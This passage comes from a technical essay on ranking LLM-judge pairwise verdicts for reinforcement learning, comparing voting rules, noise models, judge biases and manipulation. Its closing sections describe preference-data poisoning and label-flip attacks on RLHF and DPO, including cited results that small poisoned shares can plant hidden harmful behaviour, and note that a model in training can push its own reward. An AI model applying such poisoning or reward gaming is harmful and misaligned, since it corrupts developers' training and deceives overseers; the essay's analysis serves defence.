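Starting after 135°, we meet C, A, B and D, which is the most probable order.

We can see why this works by placing the vectors end to end in the order of some ranking, then adding the closing vector to form a closed polygon. The log-odds that support the ranking, minus those that oppose it, equal twice the polygon's signed area. For a fixed set of edges, the area is largest when the polygon is convex, which means its edges are in order of direction.

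Real judgments won't have exactly rank two. In the Arena-Hard profiles, the best rank-two approximation captured 89% of the squared log-odds, so CloseSort's order was only approximately optimal. The method includes a test of how much deviation is safe. In the example, the second-best order swaps B and D, and its log-likelihood is 2 lower, so C, A, B, D stays optimal as long as the deviations from rank two add up to less than 2 over the six pairs.

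When the vectors were already supplied, CloseSort ranked 18 items in 52 microseconds, about 8,400 times faster than dynamic programming. For a group of eight, it would save only a fraction of a millisecond. Accuracy would be a better reason to use it on small groups, if discarding everything beyond rank two removes noise.

### Judge calls cost far more

Judging every pair of n responses once takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 28 for eight responses and 120 for 16. With five calls per pair, the totals are 140 and 600. Judging each pair in both presentation orders, as Zhang and colleagues do to cancel position bias, doubles the number of calls.

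In *Tournament-GRPO*, training runs reached their first evaluation after 600 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight responses per prompt. This took 88.6 hours when the judge compared every pair of responses. Computing exact Kemeny rankings for all 9,600 groups would take about three seconds. Choosing Copeland over Kemeny therefore saves almost no time, while leaving out a quarter of the pairs could save hours.

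Pivoting can save calls too, if the judge compares only the pairs the program needs. With few contradictions, quicksort needs about 17 calls on average for eight responses and 51 for 16. But the ranking then depends on single verdicts, and the program never collects the extra comparisons that would reveal a mistake.

### Three tournament designs

Zhang and colleagues tested five ways to choose which responses to compare. A round robin compares every pair of responses. Anchor-based ranking compares each response with one that the model wrote at temperature 0. Seeded single elimination uses those anchor comparisons to seed a knockout, pairing the top seed with the bottom seed so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. Double elimination removes a response after two losses. A Swiss-system tournament pairs responses with equal records for a fixed number of rounds.

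They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each format on groups of eight and measured how often its travel plans beat a baseline.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

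Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination nearly matches the round robin with half the judge calls. The test had only 250 queries, so sampling error alone is about three percentage points for each result. All five formats clearly improved the model, but the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to show which format is better.

Group size had a larger effect on the win rate, which rose to 41.8% when seeded elimination used 16 responses. That takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin of eight. A developer with a fixed number of judge calls may do better to generate more responses and compare each one less often, although generating them also costs money.

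The final system also beat GRPO with separate scores, 41.8% to 16.4% on travel planning and 64.3% to 25.2% on research reports. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of tournaments, because the tournament judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while the scoring judge read only the final answer.

*Tournament-GRPO* uses repeated knockouts. In each knockout, the program pairs eight responses at random, the winners advance to the next round, and each win earns a point. Each knockout takes seven judge calls. The second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring nothing, so the program repeats the knockout and adds up the points.

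| Reward | Calls per prompt | Training hours | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Three knockouts used a quarter fewer calls than judging all pairs, took 21 fewer hours and scored six points higher at step 600. Most of the time saved can't have come from making fewer calls, because four knockouts used the same 28 calls as judging all pairs and still took 15 fewer hours. Going from four knockouts to three saved only about five more hours.

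The model trained with three knockouts also lost its lead in score, falling behind the one trained on all pairs by step 1,100. Scores rose and fell as the number of knockouts increased. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences could easily be chance. One of the five methods with separate scores reached 50.7 at step 1,100, about the same as judging all pairs.

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and science problems with checkable answers. They used a judge only when all eight attempts at a problem were right or all were wrong. Checking the answers alone would give those attempts equal rewards, and the model would learn nothing from the group. The judge compares the reasoning in each new attempt with that in the best, worst and median of the attempts that have already arrived. The second attempt has one possible opponent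 and the third has two, so eight attempts need at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 calls. Sixteen attempts would need at most 42, compared with 120 for judging every pair.

The average score over six benchmarks was 53.9 with these three live opponents, 53.5 with a round robin and 46.3 with the answer checker alone, so skipping pairs did no visible harm. Calling the judge only when needed saved more calls than the choice of opponents did. Only about 45% of groups went to the judge, which cut the round robin's average from 28 calls per group to 12.5. Using the live opponents reduced it further to 7.7. However, training steps took about a quarter longer with the live opponents than with the round robin, probably in part because the model wrote longer responses.

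### Unequal opponents and missing pairs

Win counts are a fair comparison when every response faces the same opponents, but if the program skips pairs, they also depend on which pairs it judges. Suppose the judge makes four calls among five responses: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and C beats E. These verdicts are consistent with the order A, B, C, D, E, but C has the most wins, with two. Ranking by the share of calls won puts A first (1 of 1) but still places C (2 of 3) ahead of B (1 of 2), although B beat C. C's share is higher because it faced two weaker opponents, while B's only loss was to A.

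Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of the opponents into account. Without restrictions, the fit would fail in this example because A never lost, so a higher reward for A would always fit better. They prevent this with a penalty on large rewards. If each win counts in full, their formula puts B (0.24) just ahead of C (0.22). A penalty twice as strong would put C back above B, because it pulls responses with few wins toward the average. A developer who skips many pairs should check how much the ranking depends on the strength of the penalty.

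Kemeny, Slater and ranked pairs can work with whatever arrows exist, treating a missing pair as a tie. In the example, all three rank B above C and leave only D and E undecided. With fewer judge calls, many rankings can be equally good, and the program must break ties between them. Copeland has the same weakness as win rate, since its scores also depend on which opponents a response was compared with. CloseSort and the guarantee for sorting by wins both require every pair to be judged.

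The choice of pairs also affects how much information each judge call can add. *Ranking by pairwise comparisons for Swiss-system tournaments* (2015) suggests spending a limited number of matches on participants whose order is hard to determine. Comparing a new response with the current worst, as *Reasoning Arena* does, will often just confirm the expected result. But a judge makes the most random errors on close pairs, so those pairs may need several calls each.

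Skipping pairs also hides contradictions. As with a single reference response, the arrows in a single knockout can't form a cycle, here because each loser leaves the tournament. The judge may be just as inconsistent as before, but Kemeny, Slater and ranked pairs have no cycles to correct.

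## Which rules find the right order when judgments are noisy?

If a group of responses has a true order and the judge sometimes gets a pair wrong, the rule that most often recovers that order depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random and whether they are more common when two responses are close in quality.

### Kemeny as the most probable ranking

In Condorcet's model of noise, every judge call is right with the same probability p, above one half, and the calls are independent. Suppose a ranking contradicts K of the N calls. If that ranking is the true order, K calls were wrong and the rest were right, which has probability

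p^(N−K) · (1 − p)^K = p^N · φ^K, where φ = (1 − p)/p.

Since φ is below 1, each call that a ranking contradicts makes the observed calls less probable. The maximum-likelihood ranking, under which the observed calls are most probable, is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest calls. This is Kemeny's ranking, and we can find it without knowing p. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking.

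In the four-response example, Kemeny's ranking C, A, B, D contradicts 23 of the 66 calls, and the two runners-up each contradict 24. If the judge is right 80% of the time, φ is 1/4, so the calls are four times as probable under C, A, B, D as under either runner-up. At 60% accuracy, they are only 1.5 times as probable.

Voting theorists usually apply the same idea to complete rankings, in the Mallows model. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, describe a voter who compares every pair with accuracy p and starts again if the results contain a cycle. An AI judge that answers each pair separately never starts again, so the simpler version without restarts fits it better.

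The most probable ranking doesn't always start with the response that is most likely to be the best. A response's probability of being the best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Elkind and Shah report that for voters who submit rankings, the most likely best candidate is a Borda winner when p is close to one half and a Kemeny winner when p is close to 1. The same pattern appears in the four-response example if all 24 orders are equally likely beforehand. A (first by win rate) is most likely to be the best when the judge's accuracy is below about 56%, and C (first under Kemeny) is most likely to be the best when it is higher.

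Elkind and Shah also consider true preferences that may themselves be cyclic. They define the best response as one that truly beats every other, and the probability that x is that response is proportional to the product of 1/(1 + φ^m(x, y)) over all other responses y. At 80% accuracy, D is the most likely to be best, as in the ranked pairs result, but it is only 1.2 times as likely as C. The same 66 calls can therefore favour A, C or D, depending on what we assume about the judge and the true preferences.

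### When some pairs are harder than others

If the judge's accuracy differs between pairs, a call on an easy pair is stronger evidence than a call on a hard one. Let p(x, y) be the accuracy on the pair x and y. The maximum-likelihood ranking then minimises the total weight of its reversed arrows, where the weight of an arrow from x to y is

m(x, y) · log[p(x, y) / (1 − p(x, y))].

The second factor is the log-odds that a call on this pair is right. When every pair has the same accuracy, this factor is constant, and the result is the same as using margins alone. The same formula applies when a developer pools judges. A call from a judge with 90% accuracy has weight 2.20 and one from a judge with 60% accuracy has weight 0.41, so one call from the better judge outweighs five from the other.

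The formula assumes we know each pair's accuracy in advance, but accuracy probably depends on how far apart the two responses are in the true order, which is what we are trying to find. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* derives a rule for this case. The rule can give surprising results even with three responses.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of responses once and says that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The judge is right 60% of the time on adjacent responses and 90% of the time on the best and worst. If the true order is A, B, C, the judge made one mistake, on A and C, and the probability of these calls is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If the true order is A, C, B, the judge made two mistakes, both on adjacent responses, but the probability is four times as high, at 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. Kemeny and Slater choose among the three orders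 that contradict only one call, which here are the three least probable orders.

The Bradley–Terry model falls exactly between these two cases. Its odds multiply along the order, so if neighbours have odds of 1.5 to 1, the best and worst responses have odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% accuracy. Both of the products above are then 0.111, so the cycle gives no information about the order, and the right response is to declare a tie, as win rate does. Bradley–Terry rewards follow the win rates whenever every pair has the same number of calls.

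The choice between Kemeny and win rate depends largely on how quickly the judge's accuracy rises with the gap in quality between two responses. If it doesn't rise at all, two neighbours in the true order have the same chance of beating any third response. Their results against other responses then don't help to order the two, and win rate adds noise by counting them. If accuracy rises as in Bradley–Terry, all those results are useful evidence. A developer could measure this on responses with a known order by checking how much more often the judge is right on pairs that are far apart. The evidence that judges contradict themselves more on similar responses suggests that accuracy does rise, which counts against Kemeny's assumption that it stays constant.

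### Which rules fit some model of noise

Other rules might be the best estimators under other kinds of noise. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) look for noise models that would justify the common voting rules, assuming that votes are drawn independently from the same distribution. They exclude many of these rules by showing that a maximum-likelihood rule must satisfy reinforcement. If the same ranking makes each of two batches of votes most probable, it also makes the combined votes most probable, because the probabilities of the two batches multiply.

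Copeland and ranked pairs fail this test, so neither is the maximum-likelihood rule for any such model. In the counterexample for ranked pairs, two batches of votes each produce the ranking A, B, C, D, but together they produce B, C, D, A, moving A from first to last. Slater also violates reinforcement, as an earlier example showed, so it is ruled out for the same reason. This doesn't apply when each pair has only a single call, because Slater and Kemeny are then the same rule.

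Borda is a maximum-likelihood rule for picking a winner under a model in which a vote is twice as probable for each place higher it ranks the truly best candidate. An argument in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), combined with an older theorem of Young's, implies that among neutral and continuous rules, only those that award points by place, as Borda does, are maximum-likelihood rules for picking a winner.

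These results are weaker evidence against ranked pairs than they may seem. A rule can be accurate on groups of eight without being the maximum-likelihood estimator for any noise model with independent votes. The results also depend heavily on assuming independence, since Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some model if votes can depend on each other.

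### How good is counting wins?

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the strongest statistical case for win rate. They call their method Copeland, but it counts calls won rather than majorities, so it is the win-rate rule. Each item's true score is its probability of beating an item picked at random. With n items and r calls on every pair, counting wins almost always finds the k best items if the scores of items k and k + 1 differ by at least

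8 · √(log n / (n · r)).

No method can be reliable in all cases if the gap is less than 1/56 of this amount, so win rate is optimal up to a constant factor. The proof requires no assumptions about the probabilities, which may even be cyclic.

The proof is this general because it defines the true order as the order of average win probabilities, which win rate estimates. In Bradley–Terry and many similar models, this order is also the usual order of quality. But if the true preferences are cyclic, someone who prefers Kemeny's objective would not accept the definition.

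The constant is also too large for the guarantee to be useful in small groups. With eight responses and a judge that is right 80% of the time on every pair, neighbouring scores differ by 0.075, and the formula requires about 3,000 calls per pair. Far fewer would probably be enough in practice, but we can't determine from the theorem how many, or whether Kemeny would need even fewer.

Shah and Wainwright also tested counting wins on human judgments with known answers, such as which of two piano keys has the higher pitch. The three tasks had 8 to 16 items, and between 17% and 40% of the comparisons were wrong. Counting wins consistently found the top items more accurately than fitting a Bradley–Terry model did, but Shah and Wainwright didn't test Kemeny.

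### Which errors a cycle reveals

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the greedy method they adopted from Eades, Lin and Smyth removes the right arrows. They simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses with a known order and a judge that was right between 70% and 90% of the time, running 1,000 trials for each of 25 combinations of group size and judge accuracy. On average, 85.2% of the arrows that their ranking contradicted were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. The share rose from 76.3% in groups of 8 to 91.6% in groups of 12.

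When a ranking contradicts an arrow, it reverses the order of the two responses, which helps only if the arrow is more likely wrong than right. These results are well above that threshold, but they cover only the arrows that the method reversed, not the errors it left in place. Suppose a group has six wrong arrows and the method reverses four arrows, three of which are wrong. It scores 75%, but the final ranking still has four wrong pairs because the method missed three errors and created a new one. The simulation results also don't include how many pairs win rate would have put in the wrong order.

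The simulated judge was probably noisier than current ones, too. Between 95% and almost 100% of the simulated groups contained a cycle. If random errors are as rare as the measured cycle rates suggest, many cyclic groups will contain only one wrong arrow, and we can work out exactly what Slater or Kemeny would do with one call per pair:

- If the two responses are neighbours in the true order, the error creates no cycle and stays in the ranking.
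- If they are two places apart, the error creates one cycle of three arrows. Nothing distinguishes the wrong arrow from the other two, so the rule has to guess. A wrong guess leaves two pairs in the wrong order.
- If they are further apart, the wrong arrow is the only one that all the cycles share, and the rule corrects it.

The table assumes that the error is equally likely to be on any pair.

| Group size | Error stays hidden | Rule has to guess | Rule corrects it | Wrong pairs left, on average |
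|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 25% | 21% | 54% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 13% | 12% | 76% | 0.28 |

Breaking cycles removes about half of the disorder in a group of eight but almost none in a group of four. Errors are probably concentrated on close pairs, which would make the benefit smaller. But the errors it misses are the least harmful, because they only swap neighbours.

### Fitting the noise too closely

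Kemeny finds the ranking that best fits the observed calls, but with few calls, it partly fits noise. *Close and Sort* provides evidence of this. Liu, Chen and Yan generated 5,120 sets of true preferences among 14 items, simulated 4, 16 or 64 calls on each pair, and ranked the items by several methods. These included an exact Kemeny ranking of the raw data, with log-odds as weights, and CloseSort, which first smooths the log-odds by keeping only their best rank-two approximation. The table shows each method's average loss against the true log-odds, where zero is the best possible.

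| Calls per pair | CloseSort | Exact Kemeny | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 15.1 | 16.5 |

CloseSort beat exact Kemeny in 69% of cases with four calls per pair and in 86% with 64. So an exact optimum for noisy data can be worse than an approximation that removes some of the noise. However, the true log-odds in this study had rank two by construction, the structure that the smoothing preserves. Liu, Chen and Yan acknowledge that the benefit is uncertain when real preferences don't have this structure.

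The results for Borda and Copeland are less informative about noise than they look. The true preferences were cyclic in 99.88% of the cases, so there was almost never a true order to recover. The study instead scored each ranking by Kemeny's objective on the true preferences. Borda's loss fell by only about a quarter when the number of calls rose from 4 to 64, which suggests that most of the loss came from the difference between Borda's objective and Kemeny's rather than from noise.

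The comparison on real judgments has a similar limitation. On the 1,249 seven-system profiles from the Arena-Hard benchmark that contained a three-way cycle, the average loss as a share of the total weight was 0.055 for CloseSort, 0.071 for Copeland and 0.099 for Borda. Liu, Chen and Yan measured this loss relative to the exact Kemeny ranking of the same data, so Kemeny would score zero even if the judge were wrong about every pair. The result is evidence that CloseSort approximates Kemeny well, but not that either is closer to the truth than Borda.

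### Agreement with human rankings

A better test compares each rule's rankings with an outside standard. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six language models answer the same questions and rank all six anonymous answers, including their own. For each question, they combined the six rankings with several rules and compared the results with the models' positions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The table gives the average agreement on their general question set, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

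| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Best single model | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Kemeny agreed best with the human ranking on one measure and came second on the other, to Dodgson's rule, which favours the answer that needs the fewest changes to the votes to become a Condorcet winner. Gao and colleagues conclude that Kemeny is the most effective method, but the differences are small. Judging by the published averages, the test used about 48 questions, and agreement varied so much between them that each average Pearson correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.08. The gap between Kemeny and Borda is smaller than that, so the averages alone don't establish a difference, though a paired test could still detect a consistent one.

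The leaderboard is also an imprecise standard because it gives one order of the six models for all questions, while a weaker model sometimes writes the best answer to a particular question. A rule that correctly put that answer first would lose points. The test is therefore better suited to evaluating how rules rank models than how they rank responses within a training group.

### How many calls would have to change?

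We can also compare the rules by changing a few calls and checking whether the result changes. The four-response example had 11 calls per pair and these margins: A→B 11, C→A 9, D→C 7, A→D 5, B→D 3 and B→C 1. Changing one call moves a margin by 2. The table shows how many of the 66 possible single-call changes alter first place.

| Rule | First place now | Single changes that alter it | Fewest changes needed |
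|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B tied | 6 of 66 | 1 |
| Slater | A | 6 of 66 | 1 |
| Kemeny | C | 32 of 66 | 1 |
| Ranked pairs | D | 12 of 66, all to a tie | 1 for a tie, 2 for a new winner |
| Win rate | A | 0 of 66 | 2 for a tie, 3 for a new winner |

B beat C by only 6–5, so changing one of B's six wins to a loss makes C beat B. Copeland then ties A with C instead of with B, and Slater ranks C first instead of A. The other three rules keep the same winner because they give a margin of 1 little weight in either direction.

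Kemeny is sensitive to judgments on almost every pair. If D beats C by 10–1 instead of 9–2, the ranking C, A, B, D reverses a total margin of 10 instead of 8. The rankings A, B, D, C and D, C, A, B then tie for the lowest total, 9, so C is no longer first. One more win for A against C would put A first outright, and one more win for D against A would put D first outright.

Under ranked pairs, changing one judgment can make D→C and A→D equally strong, so the tie-break decides between C and D. Changing a second can make A→D stronger and C the outright winner. Under win rate, A's margins sum to 7 and C's to 1, and it takes three changes for another response to overtake A. The lower places are less secure, since the change from 9–2 to 10–1 swaps C and D. This matters in training because every place affects a reward.

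The example was chosen to make the rules disagree, and Kemeny's three best rankings happen to be within one point of each other, so it doesn't show that Kemeny is generally unstable or that win rate is generally robust. In another group, the leading win rates could be almost equal while Kemeny's best ranking is well ahead of its rivals. A stable rule also isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always returned alphabetical order would never change its answer. A developer can calculate the gap between the two best Kemeny rankings and treat a small gap as a reason to collect more calls.

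### Biases that no rule removes

All the noise models so far assume that errors are random. A systematic error, like the preference for a confident tone mentioned earlier, goes in the same direction every time and need not create contradictions. If a judge always prefers the longer response, all five rules rank by length, and more calls only widen the margins. A reward model that scores each response separately can't produce a cycle, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that such models can reverse a preference after rewording that preserves the meaning.

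Breaking cycles can even make a biased judge's preferences less accurate. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, but the responses get longer from A to D and the judge usually prefers the longer response. It gets five of the six pairs wrong. It judges only A against D correctly, because the difference in quality is too large to miss. That correct judgment is the only one that contradicts the order by length, and it is part of every cycle. Kemeny and Slater both reverse it and return D, C, B, A, the opposite of the true order.

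This affects how we should read the 85.2% in the simulation. Liu and colleagues define their signal as the judge's output without random fluctuation, including its biases. Their method is meant to recover these noise-free judgments, which give the true order only if they are correct.

Developers have to remove bias from the judgments themselves. For position bias, they can ask about each pair in both orders. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to cancel with one judge, but other judges can dilute it. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked its own answers 0.90 places higher on average than the other models did. When the researchers combined all six rankings with Kemeny, including or excluding the models' rankings of themselves changed Haiku's average place by only 0.04. But for one version of GPT-4o, the difference fell only from 0.41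 to 0.31. The dilution comes from the five other judges, and it would be much weaker if they all shared the same bias.

### Repeated calls or cycle removal?

To reduce random errors, a developer can ask about each pair several times or use the other pairs to find contradictions. Liu and colleagues argue for the second approach because repeated calls treat each pair in isolation. But their main training comparisons don't include repeated calls, so they don't establish which approach works better.

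Repeating each call and taking the majority works well when the judge is usually right. If each call is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. This works in groups of any size and also corrects errors between neighbours in the ranking, which can't be detected from cycles, but it triples the number of calls. On a close pair where the judge is wrong 40% of the time, three calls reduce the error rate only to 35%.

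The calculation also assumes that repeated calls are independent, but a judge may make the same mistake about a pair every time. In the four-response example, Kemeny's ranking matches 65% of all calls but only 2 of the 11 calls on C and D. If every call had a 65% chance of being right, 2 or fewer of 11 calls on a given pair would be right about once in 500 cases. So either the ranking is wrong about C and D, or the judge consistently misjudges that pair. More calls on C and D would not settle which is true, but comparing them with other responses can, as long as the misjudgment is specific to that pair and not part of a general bias.

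The two approaches also work together, since extra calls are most useful in groups that contain a cycle. If a judge is right 80% of the time on every pair, about 16% of groups of three responses contain a cycle, and the developer could repeat the calls only in those groups.

| Procedure | Average calls per group | Groups with the right order |
|---|---|---|
| One call per pair, break cycles at random | 3 | 55% |
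| One call per pair, then two more on each pair if there is a cycle | 4 | At least 60% |
| Three calls on every pair | 9 | At least 72% |

The targeted version gains about five percentage points for one extra call. Making every call three times gains at least 16 points for six extra calls, which is a larger improvement overall but a smaller one per call. Most of the targeted version's remaining errors are swaps between neighbouring items, which never triggered a repeat call.

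## Who can manipulate the result, and how easily?

Unlike random errors, three parties could push a ranking in a particular direction. An annotator or a compromised judge can supply false judgments. Whoever assembles a group of responses can choose which ones the judge compares. The model in training writes the responses and gets a higher reward when they win. Most of the theory concerns false judgments, but the model is the larger problem for a developer who runs the judge.

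### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a rule that picks a single winner from three or more candidates is strategyproof only if some candidate can never win or one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Neither is true of the five rules here, so an annotator who cares only about which candidate comes first can sometimes gain by lying.

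The theorem guarantees that an annotator can gain by lying for at least one set of judgments. It doesn't show that such sets are common, that an annotator could recognise one, or that the lie would do much harm. It also assumes that a voter wants a particular outcome, which doesn't fit a judge model whose errors come from randomness or bias.

Training uses the whole ranking, so we also need to know which of two rankings a voter prefers. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that voters want the result to disagree with their true ranking on as few pairs as possible.

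| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 3 | D, B, A, C |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | A, D, C, B |

Kemeny returns D, A, B, C, which disagrees with voter 4's true ranking on four of the six pairs. If voter 4 swaps B and C on the ballot, Kemeny returns C, D, A, B, which disagrees with that true ranking on only three. But B, voter 4's favourite, drops from third place to last, so this swap would hurt an annotator who mainly wanted to promote B.

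Lederer proves that, with at least five responses and an even number of voters, no rule that treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences can prevent such lies. The result can fail when the number of voters is odd. A computer search found exceptions with four responses and three or five voters, but they don't include Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs or Copeland. With four responses and at least three voters, every rule that follows the majority graph when it is acyclic can be manipulated. With three responses, Kemeny is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably.

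Lederer also measures the most a voter can gain by lying, using the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking. The measure is the ratio of that number after lying to that number after voting honestly. For eight responses, the largest possible ratio under Kemeny is between 20 and 28. Under Borda the ratio has no limit, because the result may not agree with an honest voter on any pair. A rule that orders responses by the worst place any voter gives them lowers the largest ratio to 6, but it lets one hostile annotator send any response to the bottom or into a tie there.

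Kemeny does limit what a voter can gain by lying. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2014) defines a weaker kind of strategyproofness, which Kemeny satisfies. Under it, a lie can't make the result match the voter's true ranking on more pairs without losing a match on at least one other pair. In the example, voter 4 gains C above D and C above A by lying, but loses B above C, which the honest result had matched.

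### How hard is it to find a useful lie?

Even when a rule can't rule out lies that help a voter, such lies might be hard to work out. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposes this difficulty as a defence against manipulation and shows that Borda and Copeland don't provide it. A voter who knows everyone else's ballot can put their favoured candidate first, then fill each lower place with any remaining candidate who would not overtake the favourite from there. If no remaining candidate fits a place, no ballot can make the favourite win. Finding a useful lie becomes NP-complete if Copeland breaks ties by adding up the scores of the candidates each tied candidate beat, as some chess tournaments do.

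Ranked pairs is also hard to manipulate in this sense. Xia, Conitzer and colleagues prove in *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules* that the problem is NP-complete even for a single voter. Under Borda, it is NP-complete for two colluding voters, according to *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016). The same holds for versions of Copeland that give a tie any value except half a win. This comparison scores Copeland as wins minus losses, which is equivalent to giving a tie half a win, so that result doesn't cover it.

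Under Kemeny, the difficulty of manipulation depends on what the manipulators want. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* shows that manipulators who want one particular ranking do best by submitting that ranking. Getting a chosen candidate into first place is probably harder than an NP-complete problem, though the paper only conjectures this. De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, proves that manipulation is this hard for a generalised Kemeny rule that combines answers to logically connected questions. In that setting, even checking whether a proposed lie works can mean solving an NP-complete problem. De Haan stresses that these are worst-case results and that restricted cases may be easy.

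With eight responses in a group, a voter can submit any of 40,320 rankings. At about 0.3 milliseconds per Kemeny calculation, a program could try them all in about 12 seconds. An annotator who judges each pair separately has more options, but because of monotonicity, they only need to consider those that favour the response they want to win in all seven of its pairs. That leaves about two million ways to answer the other 21 pairs, which would take around ten minutes to test under Kemeny.

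*Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that the difficulty of manipulating ranked pairs comes from the number of candidates, so manipulation is computationally easy when there are few candidates, even with many voters. One exception is manipulation by a coalition whose members' votes have different weights, which is NP-complete with only five candidates.

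A manipulator's lack of information is better protection, because all these calculations assume that the manipulator knows the other judgments. An annotator who sees only their own assignments doesn't know them, but someone with access to the stored dataset does.

### Margin of victory

Another approach is to count the judgments an attacker would have to change. In *Margin of Victory in Tournaments*, Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2020) define a winner's margin of victory as the smallest number of pairwise results that someone must reverse to stop it being a winner. They interpret this as the cost of bribing voters or fixing matches. In *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, Döring and Peters (2024) extend the definition to repeated comparisons, counting each changed judgment separately.

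With one call per pair and no cycle, changing one call is always enough to change the winner. Reversing the verdict on the top two responses produces another consistent order with the second response first, and all five rules return that order. With more calls per pair, the number of changes needed depends on both the rule and the judgments. In each group below, the judge made five calls per pair, and all five rules return A, B, C, D. Each number is how many calls must change before A is no longer alone in first place.

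| Judgments | Copeland and Slater | Kemeny and ranked pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 3–2 and beats C and D 5–0; the other results are 3–2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A beats B, C and D 4–1; the other results are 5–0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A beats C 3–2; the other results are 5–0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the first group, one changed call lets B beat every other response, so B comes first under any Condorcet-consistent rule. A's large wins over C and D keep it first only under win rate. In the second group, A leads B by 12 calls to 11 in total, and one changed call between them puts B ahead on win rate. One changed call can't reverse a 4–1 majority, so the results under the other four rules stay the same.

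The third group separates rules that use only majorities from rules that use margins. One changed call makes C beat A, which creates a cycle of A, B and C. Copeland and Slater give the three wins equal weight and return a three-way tie for first place. Kemeny and ranked pairs overrule C's 3–2 win because the other two wins in the cycle are unanimous. An attacker can therefore do more by changing a narrow pair under a majority-only rule, but changes to a lopsided pair have no effect under such a rule until they reverse the majority. Using margins doesn't always help, since Kemeny was the rule most sensitive to single changes in the four-response example analysed earlier.

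Döring and Peters suggest a recount when the margin of victory is low, which here would mean more judge calls on that group. The margin is easy to calculate for win rate. If it is high, changing a few calls would not change the winner, but the winner still may not be the best response.

### Flipped labels in preference data

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack on stored preference data. A label-flip attack reverses some existing judgments, and a data-injection attack adds new responses and judgments.

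Attackers can manipulate a model by corrupting a small share of its preference data. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which inserting 0.5% poisoned data gave a DPO-trained model a hidden harmful behaviour, and others in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading offline training by injecting data may require a large poisoned set.

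The effect of flipping a label is easy to calculate in simple models. Let z be the log-odds that the model in training assigns to the first response being better. DPO's loss is −log σ(z) if the label favours the first response and −log σ(−z) if it favours the second, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The second loss minus the first is z. In a log-linear model, z is a linear function of the parameters, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this to analyse which labels an attacker would flip. Large language models aren't log-linear, so the calculation is only a guide for them.

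*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a poisoned dataset and searches for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. An attacker may therefore need fewer flips than earlier experiments used. The paper also notes that existing defences gave limited protection in those experiments. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of random or deliberate flips.

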